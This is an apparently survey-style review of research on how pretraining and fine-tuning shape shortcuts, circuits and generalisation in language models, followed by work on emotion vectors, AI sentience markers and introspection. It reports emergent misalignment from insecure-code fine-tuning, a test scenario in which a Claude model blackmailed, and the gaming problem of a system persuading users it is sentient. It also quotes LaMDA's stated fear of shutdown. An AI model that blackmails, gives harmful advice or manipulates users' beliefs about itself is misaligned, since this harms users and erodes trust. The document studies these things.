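McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS to distinguish the heuristics from real inference. It has 30,000 sentence pairs from 30 templates, and the heuristics give the right answer for exactly half of them. Of the four models they tested, only BERT, an early Google language model, had broad pretraining. All four did well on ordinary MNLI questions. On HANS, they were nearly always right when the heuristics were right, but their accuracy was mostly below 10% when the heuristics were wrong, where guessing would give 50%. BERT did better than the others on some types of sentence,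 but it scored 0% on pairs that only swap subject and object, such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

BERT probably had the information it needed, since another study had found that it was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore blame the training data more than the models' capacity. When they added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MNLI, most of the models did very well on HANS, and BERT's accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at about 84%.

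The extra data didn't always teach the general rule, though. In one experiment, the researchers left out passive sentences where the answer was yes but kept many where it was no. BERT then got every example of the missing kind wrong, probably because it had replaced its old shortcut with a new one, that a passive premise means no.

### Having a feature and preferring it

A model can represent a feature and still not use it when it learns something new. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured how much pretraining a model needs before it uses the features it represents. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with the same design as BERT, to sort sentences into two classes. In one task, every sentence in the first class had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" before "a". The model could learn either the rule about grammar or the rule about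 word order, since both fitted the training data perfectly. The researchers then tested it on sentences that the two rules would classify differently.

There were 20 such tasks, each of which paired one of four linguistic features with one of five surface features, such as capitalisation or sentence length. The score is the Matthews correlation between the model's predictions and the linguistic labels,

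$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}},$$

where $TP$ and $TN$ count correct predictions for the two classes and $FP$ and $FN$ count the errors. A model that always follows the linguistic rule scores 1, and one that always follows the surface rule scores −1. A model that follows the linguistic rule on three quarters of the sentences in each class scores 0.5.

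Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 models on between 1 million and 1 billion words and compared them with the public version of RoBERTa, which was pretrained on about 30 billion. In separate tests, most of the models represented most of the features well. But when every training example for the task fit both a surface rule and a linguistic rule, all 12 clearly preferred surface rules. Only the public model often chose the linguistic rule, and it still chose the surface rule much of the time.

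The researchers then replaced a few of the ambiguous sentences with counterexamples that fit only the linguistic rule. The table shows roughly how many counterexamples in a training set of 10,000 it took for most models to switch to that rule.

| Words in pretraining | Counterexamples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100 |
| 10 million or 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
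| About 30 billion | Mixed results even with none |

The account of cheap rules by Marty and colleagues suggests a way to read these numbers. Both rules fit the ambiguous sentences equally well, so adding more of them can't change which rule is cheaper. Only counterexamples can. If the surface rule wastes $c$ bits on each one, then $m$ counterexamples make the linguistic rule cheaper when

$$m\,c > L_{\text{linguistic}} - L_{\text{surface}},$$

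where each $L$ is the number of bits the model needs to describe that rule, given what it already knows. If the linguistic rule takes 200 bits more and each counterexample costs 5 bits, the model should switch after 40 of them. On this reading, pretraining makes the linguistic rule less expensive relative to the surface one, as Marty and colleagues predicted it might.

It is less clear that breadth caused the improvement. The four smaller datasets all mixed Wikipedia and self-published books in about the same proportions, so the improvement up to 1 billion words came with more text from the same two sources. The public model's data also included news, web pages and stories, but there was 30 times as much of it. The researchers also used smaller models for smaller datasets, so model size may account for part of the trend.

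#### Other ways to acquire the preference

Later results from models trained on small amounts of text mostly agree. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train language models on about as much language as a child might encounter. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports largely negative scores on Warstadt's tasks, meaning that the models preferred surface rules. A few entries with a modified design or a carefully ordered curriculum, including ELC-BERT, did much better. But *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) gives ELC-BERT an overall score of −0.01 after training on 10 million words, which indicates no preference, and concludes that models can hardly acquire a linguistic preference from fewer than 100 million words.

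In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained models first on formal languages, which are artificial systems of symbols with strict rules, and then on ordinary text. The formal languages that helped most had long-distance dependencies like those in real sentences. With this preparation, a model with 1 billion weights needed 33% fewer tokens to reach the same loss and generalised better on linguistic tests. Attention heads that formed during the formal-language training were still crucial for the model's grammar after it had learned English. A well-chosen narrow dataset can therefore supply components that broad training keeps, and provide some of the benefits that people usually credit to breadth.

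### How pretrained models use rare counterexamples

McCoy and colleagues left open how many counterexamples a model needs to abandon the word-overlap rule. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, found that a few can be enough for a broadly pretrained model. They fine-tuned five models on MNLI and tested them on HANS, where a model that always answers yes gets 50%.

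| Model | Pretraining text | Accuracy on MNLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, random weights | None | 67.9% | 49.9% |
| BERT-base | 16 GB | 84.5% | 62.5% |
| BERT-large | 16 GB | 86.2% | 71.4% |
| RoBERTa-base | 160 GB | 87.4% | 74.1% |
| RoBERTa-large | 160 GB | 89.1% | 77.1% |

The larger models' success on HANS depended on their fine-tuning data, so pretraining alone probably hadn't taught them what inference is. Tu and colleagues counted 727 MNLI pairs that contradict the word-overlap rule, less than 0.2% of the data. They then ranked all the pairs with the answer no by how many words the two sentences shared, and removed the pairs that shared the most. When they had removed 6.4% of the data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their scores.

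Pretraining therefore helped the models learn more from the few counterexamples to the shortcut in their fine-tuning data. The model with random weights learned nothing useful from the same 727 counterexamples. When the data contained no counterexamples, pretraining did not enable the models to reject the shortcut.

How much pretraining helps also depends on how hard the general rule is to learn. Tu and colleagues repeated the comparison on a task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing. The shortcut is to say yes if the questions contain the same words, and the training data had 247 counterexamples. On PAWS, a test set designed so that the shortcut fails, the model trained from random weights scored 40.6% and the pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6%. PAWS sentences are longer and more complicated than those in HANS. Models trained directly on about 12,000 examples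 of each quickly reached 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

Training time also matters. BERT's accuracy on ordinary MNLI questions stopped improving after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on the rare counterexamples fell more slowly than the average loss. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) confirms that fine-tuning BERT for more than ten passes significantly improves its HANS score. Stopping training as soon as ordinary accuracy levelled off, as is common, would have produced a model that still depended on the shortcut.

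Tu and colleagues also fine-tuned models on several related datasets at once. With well-chosen extra tasks, this improved accuracy on the difficult examples, mainly because the models generalised better from the few counterexamples in the original dataset. This partly supports the argument from breadth, since more tasks made the general rule easier to learn, but the data still had to contain some evidence favouring that rule.

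### The same question in newer models

Models with far more pretraining than BERT still use word overlap as a shortcut. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on a small part of MNLI. Both scored 92–93% on ordinary questions. On HANS, they got over 99% right when word overlap gave the correct answer, but only 39.2% (Llama) and 45.1% (Qwen) when it didn't. Their overall HANS scores of about 70% are no better than those of BERT-large in 2020. The comparison slightly disadvantages the newer models, because a small part of MNLI contains fewer counterexamples to the shortcut than the whole, but their pretraining also included vastly more text from which to learn what one sentence implies about another.

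Gao and colleagues also designed a task in which two equally simple rules fit every training example. Each of the 200 examples gives two numbers and an answer that is 2 more than the first and 2 less than the second, such as 8 and 12 with the answer 10. For 17 and 5, adding 2 to the first number gives 19, but subtracting 2 from the second gives 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama followed the first rule on 65.3% of test questions and the second on 34.7%, so it apparently always used one of the two rules but never settled on either. Pretraining made both rules easy without strongly favoring one.

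Stating the right rule in the training prompts barely helped. When the researchers then tested the model without the statement, it followed the intended rule only about half the time. They had more success when they also trained the model to do badly if the prompt stated the wrong rule. Their loss was

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda\,(\mathcal{L}_{+} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{-}),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_0$ is the ordinary loss, $\mathcal{L}_{+}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{-}$ are the losses on prompts with the right and the wrong rule, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set how much the extra terms count. The model then followed the intended rule at least 96% of the time, even without any statement in the test prompt. Someone who knows which rule is right can therefore use a pretrained model's understanding of language in place of counterexamples. The method helped much less with HANS, where Llama's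 score on the difficult half rose from 39.2% to 47.5%.

Another of their tests used a partly reliable shortcut. Some of the medical cases in the fine-tuning data included an early suggestion about the diagnosis, and the suggestion was correct 70% of the time. The fine-tuned Llama diagnosed 65.8% of test cases correctly without a suggestion but only 37.0% with a misleading one. The model may already have been inclined to trust suggestions before fine-tuning, so this drop doesn't show how much the fine-tuning data contributed.

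*LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025) finds that broadly pretrained language models already use word frequency as a clue to whether one sentence implies another, and that narrow fine-tuning makes them rely on it more. The clue often works because general words tend to be more common than specific ones, and many inferences go from the specific to the general. The tests covered several models with about 8 billion weights and one with 70 billion.

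Size alone doesn't seem to protect a model from irrelevant cues in its training data. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) describes three Llama models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, that learned an instruction-following task from pairs of better and worse answers. When an irrelevant cue appeared in 90% of the training data instead of 10%, their average accuracy fell from 40.1% to 37.1%. The largest model's accuracy fell the most, though by only 4.2 percentage points.

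#### Variety in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on varied counterexamples can help a model resist shortcuts absent from its training data. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied models that answer questions about images, where a shortcut might be to identify an object by its usual surroundings. Fine-tuning on varied examples where such clues were misleading improved the models' accuracy on misleading clues that weren't in the training set. But it also made them less accurate on ordinary images, where the clues are helpful, unless the training data also included ordinary images. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to rely less on familiar clues in general.

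Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave pretrained models the same information either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. Overall, the models drew more flexible conclusions from the prompt, with some exceptions. The models evidently had procedures for drawing these conclusions, but fine-tuning didn't always connect the new information to those procedures. Fine-tuning worked better when its data also included conclusions that a model had drawn from prompts.

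### An existing circuit that works better

A model's behaviour can't show whether fine-tuning built a new mechanism or adjusted one learned in pretraining. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) compared a model's circuits for entity tracking before and after fine-tuning. In this task, the prompt states what is in each of seven boxes, for example that the apple is in box F, and then asks about one of them.

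"Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms: A Case Study on Entity Tracking" compares how well Llama-7B and three models fine-tuned from it track which box holds which object. Vicuna-7B was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat-7B and FLoat-7B on arithmetic. Goat's training used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and learns a small correction to them, while FLoat's changed the weights directly. Training on arithmetic raised accuracy on the box task from 66% to 82%, although the two tasks have no obvious connection.

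Prakash and colleagues first mapped the circuit in the original Llama. They patched the connections between attention heads with activations from an unrelated prompt, kept the connections where patching most reduced the probability of the right answer, and then removed heads that made little difference, which left a circuit of 72 heads. They measured this circuit's accuracy with every other head set to its average output, first in the original Llama and then, without any adjustment, in the other models.

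| Model | Whole model | Original circuit only | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
| Vicuna-7B | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat-7B | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat-7B | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored 0% or 1%. In the models trained on arithmetic, the old circuit alone was more accurate than the whole original Llama.

The researchers also worked out what the heads do. Suppose one prompt asks about the first box in its list and another, with different boxes and objects, asks about the third. If a group of heads carries the position of the box in question, copying its activations from the second prompt into the first should make the model name the first prompt's third object. Two groups of heads behaved this way, and another group used the position to fetch the object. The groups had the same roles in all four models.

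To find out which step had improved, Prakash and colleagues ran Goat and the original Llama on the same prompt and replaced the output of some of Llama's heads with the output of the same heads in Goat. Replacing the heads that fetch the object was enough to raise Llama to Goat's accuracy. Replacing the heads that pass on the position also helped, but less. The results were the same with FLoat. Since the swaps worked, the fine-tuned models must still encode this information in a form the original can use.

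This doesn't prove that the fetching heads themselves changed. Their output in Goat depends on everything Goat computed in earlier layers, including its MLPs, which the circuit analysis took as given. Copying that output also carries over the effects of any improvements in those layers.

Fine-tuning also added heads to the circuit. When the researchers mapped the circuits of the fine-tuned models Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones, so the method hadn't changed. The study covers one task and one family of models, and Prakash and colleagues say that finding out whether the result is typical will require testing more of both. It would also help to know whether arithmetic uses these heads, since that would explain why training on it improves the tracking of boxes.

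### Thin wrappers over old abilities

If fine-tuning mostly adjusts what is already there, an ability may survive even when the model no longer shows it. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, tested this on small transformers whose pretraining they controlled. Among other tasks, the networks learned to count how often the letters a, b or c occurred in a string. The researchers then fine-tuned them to count only b. In some or all of the fine-tuning strings, b occurred exactly once more than a, so a network could get the right answer by counting a and adding 1:

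$$\text{answer} = g(f(x)), \qquad f(x) = \text{number of a's}, \quad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call the small added step $g$ a "wrapper" around the old ability $f$.

Whether the networks took this shortcut depended on how often they had counted b in pretraining. When only 0.1% of the counting examples had been about b, the fine-tuned networks did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. When 10% or 30% had been about b, they learned to count b properly, as long as the shortcut failed on at least some of the fine-tuning strings. These networks weren't good at counting b before fine-tuning, so they hadn't simply kept a skill they had already mastered.

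This is the clearest evidence that pretraining changes which solution is easiest to learn, and it shows that the change can favor either the shortcut or the intended solution. The networks that had little training on b had plenty on a, which made the shortcut easy to learn. Pretraining on varied text should therefore help a model avoid a shortcut when the text covers the feature the task needs, but it could make the shortcut easier to learn when the text mostly covers something correlated with that feature.

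#### Recovering the original ability

Further experiments suggest that the wrappers are thin. When the researchers fine-tuned a network with steps a hundredth the size of those used in pretraining, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count a's and damaged its new ability to the same degree. A linear probe could also usually recover the number of a's from the fine-tuned network, even though the network no longer gave that number as its answer.

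The third experiment retrained the fine-tuned networks to count a. Networks that had practiced counting b enough in pretraining recovered this ability within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison network that had learned to count b but never a needed about 4,500 steps, which also had to be larger.

They repeated this last test on models that write short children's stories. These models had learned to include plot twists on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. In one version, 12% of the fine-tuned model's stories still had a twist, the same as for a control model whose pretraining contained no twists. Both models were then trained to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had one, compared with 31% of the control's, and after 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. Most of these percentages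 are close to multiples of one sixteenth, so each may come from only about 16 stories. But the training loss also fell much faster in the models that had previously learned to write twists.

The size of the training steps limits how far these results extend. Small steps can't move the weights far, so it isn't surprising that old abilities survive them. With larger steps, probes recovered the number of a's less well from some of the networks. Jain and colleagues argue that small steps are normal practice, so the results from small steps are the relevant ones for most fine-tuned models.

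### When the connections change

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) describes larger changes. It scores each connection $e$ between components by

$$s(e) = \Delta a_e \cdot \bar{g}_e,$$

where $\Delta a_e$ is the difference in what the connection carries on two contrasting inputs and $\bar{g}_e$ is the average gradient of the loss with respect to it. The circuit consists of the connections in the top 5%. By comparing the circuits before and after fine-tuning, the study finds that connections come and go mostly in the middle layers, while new components appear mainly in the middle and later ones. The early layers hardly change. The study describes the result as a new circuit.

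Some of this disagreement with Prakash and colleagues may come from the method. A connection that moves from just below the top 5% to just above it counts as new, even if its role has barely changed. A connection can also drop out of the top 5% simply because others became stronger. Prakash and colleagues tested whether the old circuit still worked in the new model, which is less sensitive to small changes but can miss additions. The two methods could therefore give different results on the same network. For example, Goat's circuit was more than twice the size of the original, yet the original still accounted for most of the performance. Running the old circuit inside the models from the 2025 study, and copying activations between the versions, would show whether their new connections also serve new functions.

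### When a narrow lesson spreads

Arithmetic training improved a skill with no obvious connection to arithmetic. Narrow training can also cause harmful behaviour outside the training task. In the best-known case, Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that fine-tuning language models on insecure computer code changed how they responded to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, where misalignment means behaviour that goes against what a model's developers or users want, such as giving harmful advice.

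The training data here are ambiguous in the same way as Warstadt's sentences. Examples of insecure code fit both a narrow rule (write insecure code when asked for code) and a general one (behave harmfully whatever the request). The loss can't separate the two rules because every request in the dataset is for code. The narrow rule needs an extra condition that limits it to code. If pretraining has already given the model a representation of harmful behaviour that covers many subjects, strengthening it everywhere may take a smaller change than strengthening it only for code.

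A general solution could have an advantage in efficiency or in stability. It is more efficient if it reaches the same loss with a smaller change to the weights, and more stable if its loss rises less when something disturbs those weights. To compare the two, an experimenter first needs a model that has learned only the narrow rule. One way to get it is to penalise any change in the model's answers to unrelated questions:

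$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{narrow}} + \beta\, D\big(p_{\text{before}},\, p_{\text{after}}\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far the probabilities of those answers have moved and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The penalty does the job of the counterexamples in Warstadt's experiment. If the model can reach a low loss with it but never does so without it, the narrow solution exists and ordinary training prefers the general one.

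Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrow solutions by varying the learning schedule of one narrow fine-tuning task. They hoped that some of the resulting models would learn the task equally well but behave better elsewhere, and found no strong examples. This fits the idea that the general solution is easier to reach, but the search covered only one task, and changing the schedule adds no information that would favour the narrow rule.

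Their other results connect the spread to what the model had learned before. A question's activations before the narrow fine-tuning could predict how well aligned the model's answer would be afterwards. This worked with activations from both the purely pretrained model and the version trained to follow instructions. Fine-tuning also shifted the activations for training prompts and for unrelated questions in similar directions. The shifts were more alike when the activations for the two kinds of prompt had occupied more of the same directions before fine-tuning.

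These findings suggest that what a model learns from a narrow task spreads through representations that pretraining made common to different subjects, as the argument from breadth predicts. However, Zhang and colleagues also report that the misalignment affects some questions much more than others. A single switch from good to bad behaviour would probably affect them more equally. The unevenness fits a looser kind of sharing, in which the model answers each question using some components it also uses for the training task and some specific to that question.

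The similarity of the shifts is also only a correlation. Fine-tuning might move most activations in one direction for a trivial reason, such as a change in answer style, while something else causes the harm. An experimenter could test this by removing the common shift both while the model answers unrelated questions and while it writes code. If the harmful answers and the insecure code both disappear, the same change causes both. If only the answers improve, the model has learned to write insecure code through a separate mechanism, and the broad harm is a side effect that training could in principle avoid.

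## Whether findings from single-task models carry over to language models

Researchers have found that models use heuristics to do arithmetic and play board games. Some people think these heuristics are typical of what models do in open conversation, while others dismiss them as a product of narrow training.

### Two inferences

The argument for carrying the findings over has three premises:

1. Networks that do arithmetic or play board games rely on heuristics.
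2. Language models have a similar design and learn by the same procedure, gradient descent.
3. A similar design and procedure lead to the same kind of mechanism, whatever the task.

The argument's conclusion is that language models rely on heuristics in everything they do, including when they talk about themselves. The first premise is only partly true, since some small models trained on addition learned exact procedures and the chess network Leela learned some look-ahead. The third premise is even weaker, because Li and Webb's networks had the same design and were trained the same way but learned different mechanisms from different data.

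The opposite argument also has three premises:

1. Narrow training lets a network succeed by a shortcut.
2. Broad training removes shortcuts, because a rule that exploits one task fails on others.
3. A finding carries over only if both kinds of training favour the same mechanism.

Some findings from narrowly trained networks apply to language models, contrary to the argument's conclusion that they are irrelevant. The heuristic neurons for arithmetic were found in broadly trained models, and Llama 3.1 still used word overlap as a shortcut after fine-tuning, so broad training does not rule out shortcuts. The third premise is also too strict, because some findings don't depend on the training data. For example, the number of layers limits how many dependent steps any transformer can take in one pass. The chess network Leela can also represent the right move and still play another, so a successful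 probe is weak evidence about behaviour in a language model too.

### A narrow network or a narrow task

Othello-GPT and the arithmetic in Llama3-8B support different conclusions, though people often cite them together. Othello-GPT, which was narrowly trained, shows that gradient descent can produce many local rules in a transformer, but not how often this happens when a network has other things to learn. The arithmetic in Llama3-8B is direct evidence that broad pretraining doesn't always replace heuristics with an algorithm, because researchers examined a narrow skill inside a broadly trained model.

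Extending the arithmetic findings to Llama3-8B's other tasks means generalizing across tasks rather than across kinds of training. Suppose the four arithmetic operations were a random sample of the model's tasks, and all four used heuristics. If a share $q$ of its tasks worked differently, the chance of this result would be $(1-q)^4$. That stays above 5% until $q$ reaches about 0.53, so the result would not be surprising even if half the model's tasks worked differently. The actual evidence is weaker, because the operations share many neurons and researchers didn't choose them at random. Arithmetic is convenient to study because its inputs are short and each has one right answer.

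Conversation has neither advantage. The distinction between heuristics and algorithms is hard to apply there, because a question like "How was your day?" has no agreed set of right answers. Whether two tasks share a component is a clearer question, because researchers can test it with an intervention.

### What has to match

Trott's five axes give a more careful way to compare mechanisms across models. He tested two of the axes on attention heads that attend mostly to the preceding word.

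| Axis | What has to match | Result in Trott's test |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The job the components do | Not tested |
| Development | When they appear in training | Close match |
| Position | Their layer or relative depth | Weak match |
| Relations | How they interact with other components | Not tested |
| Configuration | Their place or shape in the space of weights | Not tested |

Trott considers function the only axis on which two circuits must match to count as doing the same thing. Matches on the other axes add confidence. But he identified the heads by where they attend and didn't test what they contribute to predictions, so his experiment doesn't establish whether their functions match, as he acknowledges.

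The curves showing how the heads formed had an average correlation of 0.99 between runs of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes, although larger models formed the heads earlier and more sharply. All the models had the same design and read the same text, so the test can't show whether a match would hold if the data changed from narrow to broad. Trott deliberately chose an easy case, reasoning that findings that don't carry over there are unlikely to carry over anywhere.

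Trott's most promising candidate is the induction head, the general solution to Kawata's copying task. Induction heads appear in models of many sizes, at similar points in training and similar relative depths, and work with heads that track the previous token. He suggests that they are common because repeating an earlier sequence is useful for predicting text. Small networks trained only on copying can learn them too, so findings about them might well carry over in both directions.

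A neuron that detects a diagonal of Othello discs has no obvious counterpart in ordinary text, so it can't be matched by function to one in a language model. People want to carry over the broader claim that the Othello network uses many local rules. That claim is about the kind of mechanism, which isn't on Trott's list. For it to carry over, the conditions that produced the rules would have to hold for language models too. Earlier experiments suggest that these include the variety of the data, the encoding of the input and the number of dependent steps the task requires. Trott hopes that researchers will learn to predict mechanisms from such properties, but no one can yet do so for a whole conversation.

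### Predicting how people describe their feelings

A language model continuing a person's account of missing a sister's wedding because of a cancelled flight might reach the words "When I heard, I felt" and predict "devastated". At least three mechanisms could produce this prediction.

The model could have stored phrases that link words such as "missed" and "wedding" to typical expressions of disappointment. It could use a general model of speakers to infer what someone in this situation would feel, and predict both words and actions from that. Or its answer could depend on an internal state that also controls the model's own processing, even when it isn't portraying anyone. Interventions would have different effects under each of these mechanisms.

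| Intervention | Stored phrases | General model of speakers | State used elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply an edit measured on one wording to a very different wording | Little effect | Changes the description | Changes the description |
| Make the speaker's represented emotion calmer | No single representation to change | Changes the speaker's words and actions, whoever the speaker is | Also changes the speaker's words and actions |
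| Apply the same edit during a task with no speaker, such as copying a table | No systematic effect | No systematic effect | Changes how the model does the task |

The last test would need a control edit of the same size in a random direction, since a large enough edit can affect almost anything. The mechanisms could also coexist, with stored phrases handling common situations and a model of speakers handling unusual ones.

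#### Emotion vectors in Claude

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports some of these interventions on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and told it not to name the emotion. To get an "emotion vector" for each emotion, they averaged the model's activations over its stories, subtracted the average for all emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text.

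The vectors also responded to situations in other texts. In one pair of prompts, a user felt great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol. The vector for "terrified" was more active in the later layers at the dangerous dose, though the prompts differed by only one digit. Stored phrases alone would not easily explain this, unless the model had also stored a rule about Tylenol.

Much of the evidence supports the idea that the language model has a general representation of speakers. It used nearly the same vectors for the emotions of a human speaker, the AI assistant and characters called Person 1 and Person 2, and separate vectors for the emotions of whoever wasn't speaking. The patterns were broadly similar before and after the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, so Sofroniew and colleagues think they came largely from pretraining.

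The vectors affect choices as well as descriptions. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and gave each activity an Elo score, a chess-style rating. Adding the "blissful" vector to an activity raised its score by an average of 212 points, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a gain of 212 points turns an even choice into a 77% preference. In a test scenario where an earlier version of the model used blackmail 22% of the time, increasing "desperate" made blackmail more common and increasing "calm" made it less common.

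These results are strong evidence of shared computation, but they don't show whether the vectors are part of a model of speakers or a state that the language model also uses elsewhere. The assistant is a speaker whose words the language model predicts. If the language model represents that speaker as desperate, we would expect more desperate actions under either account. Testing the vectors on tasks with no speaker would better distinguish the two.

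The researchers also looked for a lasting emotional state and found no convincing sign of one. The vectors mostly tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the next few words. A probe trained to read a speaker's underlying emotion did well on artificial dialogues, but in natural documents it picked out passages with little emotional content. The model could still track an emotion by attending to earlier text, or represent it in a form the probes missed.

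### Why behaviour alone can't decide

Andrews and Birch begin *To know if we've created sentient AI, we first need to understand animal sentience* with a real self-description by a language model. In conversations with the Google engineer Blake Lemoine, LaMDA produced text describing "a very deep fear of being turned off". Lemoine came to believe that LaMDA was sentient, meaning capable of feeling.

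Scientists who study animals look for markers of sentience, which are behaviour or physiology that suggest an animal can feel. These markers are harder to interpret in a language model. Built In's *Testing for Sentience in AI* explains that a system could show them because it is sentient or because it has learned how to persuade people. Birch calls this the gaming problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, he contrasts a language model with a mouse, which hasn't learned what humans find persuasive.

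The difference can be written as a change in the odds. If $S$ means that a system is sentient and $M$ that it shows a marker, then

$$\frac{P(S\mid M)}{P(\neg S\mid M)} = \frac{P(M\mid S)}{P(M\mid \neg S)} \times \frac{P(S)}{P(\neg S)}.$$

Suppose a sentient animal would show a marker 90% of the time and a non-sentient one 5% of the time. Seeing the marker then multiplies the odds of sentience by 18. If a language model trained on human writing would show the marker 90% of the time whether or not it was sentient, seeing it leaves the odds unchanged. More generally, the marker is weaker evidence whenever training makes it likely without sentience.

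Gaming doesn't require a wish to deceive. A system trained to keep users engaged might do better if they believed it had feelings. An extract from the essay published by LSE (2023) makes the general point that a non-sentient system could further many objectives by persuading users that it was sentient. Even without such an objective, predicting human text is enough to produce human descriptions of fear.

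Birch suggests looking for "deep computational markers" beneath the behaviour, though he doesn't claim to know which would be decisive. According to Scientific American's *Could Pain Help Test AI for Sentience?*, he and his colleagues based a newer test on experiments that measured what level of electric shock made hermit crabs abandon their shells. Testing a model's choices avoids relying on what it says about itself. But human writing also describes how people trade pain against other goals, so a model could learn those choices from text too.

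### Testing whether a model can report its own state

Experiments on introspection go beyond observing behaviour by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports change. In the main experiment of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded a model's activations for a concept, such as text in capital letters, and subtracted its activations for a control prompt. He then added the difference to the model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models he tested, noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength.

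In another experiment, he inserted the out-of-place word "bread" as Claude's reply. When asked about the word, Claude usually called it an accident. If he had also injected the concept of bread into the activations before that word, Claude was more likely to accept the reply as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the visible text.

Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. A report must be accurate, depend causally on the state it describes, do so without relying on the model's own written output, and come from an internal representation of that state. He didn't demonstrate the last condition directly. He also stresses that failures are the norm and notes that models can misdescribe how they do calculations.

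#### Noticing without knowing what

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the main experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar et al., 2026) studied how a smaller open model, Gemma3-27B, detects injections. In the table, the figures for Qwen and Llama are the highest at any layer and count only coherent answers. "Without refusals" means that the researchers removed a direction in the activations that makes the model refuse requests.

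| Model | Noticed an injection | Named the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 53.9% | 13.9% | 0 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 31.7% | 12.9% | 0 of 50 |
| Gemma3-27B | 10.8% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Gemma3-27B without refusals | 63.8% | 24.1% | 7.3% |

Zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. When Qwen named the wrong concept, it said "apple" 74.8% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something is unusual without knowing what it is. Some of the detections may also reflect a tendency to say yes. At one setting, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands, and at many layers it was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. But at the layers the researchers consider most reliable, it reported its own injections more often than it made these other claims.

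In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found more sensitivity to content. When they gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection of earlier injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The model's guesses among nine concepts then carried 1.05 bits of information about the right one, out of a possible 3.17. Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the model more likely to name that concept anyway, so a correct guess needn't come from recognising the injection.

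#### A possible shortcut

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) points out that in Lindsey's design, "my activations were altered" and "something is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so a model could succeed by detecting anything odd. To separate the two claims, the researchers added prompts that told the model it was obsessed with a concept but left its activations alone. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported these prompts as injections, and still couldn't tell the prompts from real injections when "manipulated prompt" was offered as an answer. The models therefore failed the kind of reversal test that exposes shortcuts in image classifiers. The researchers couldn't run the test on the Claude models Lindsey used.

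Researchers found a simpler shortcut than self-inspection in experiments where models learn to predict labels calculated from their own activations. In one study, models had to say whether their stored knowledge or a false claim in the prompt influenced them more. Llama 3-70B predicted one set of labels with 46% accuracy. A probe given only the initial embeddings of two names from the question reached 50%, so success on this task doesn't require a model to inspect itself.

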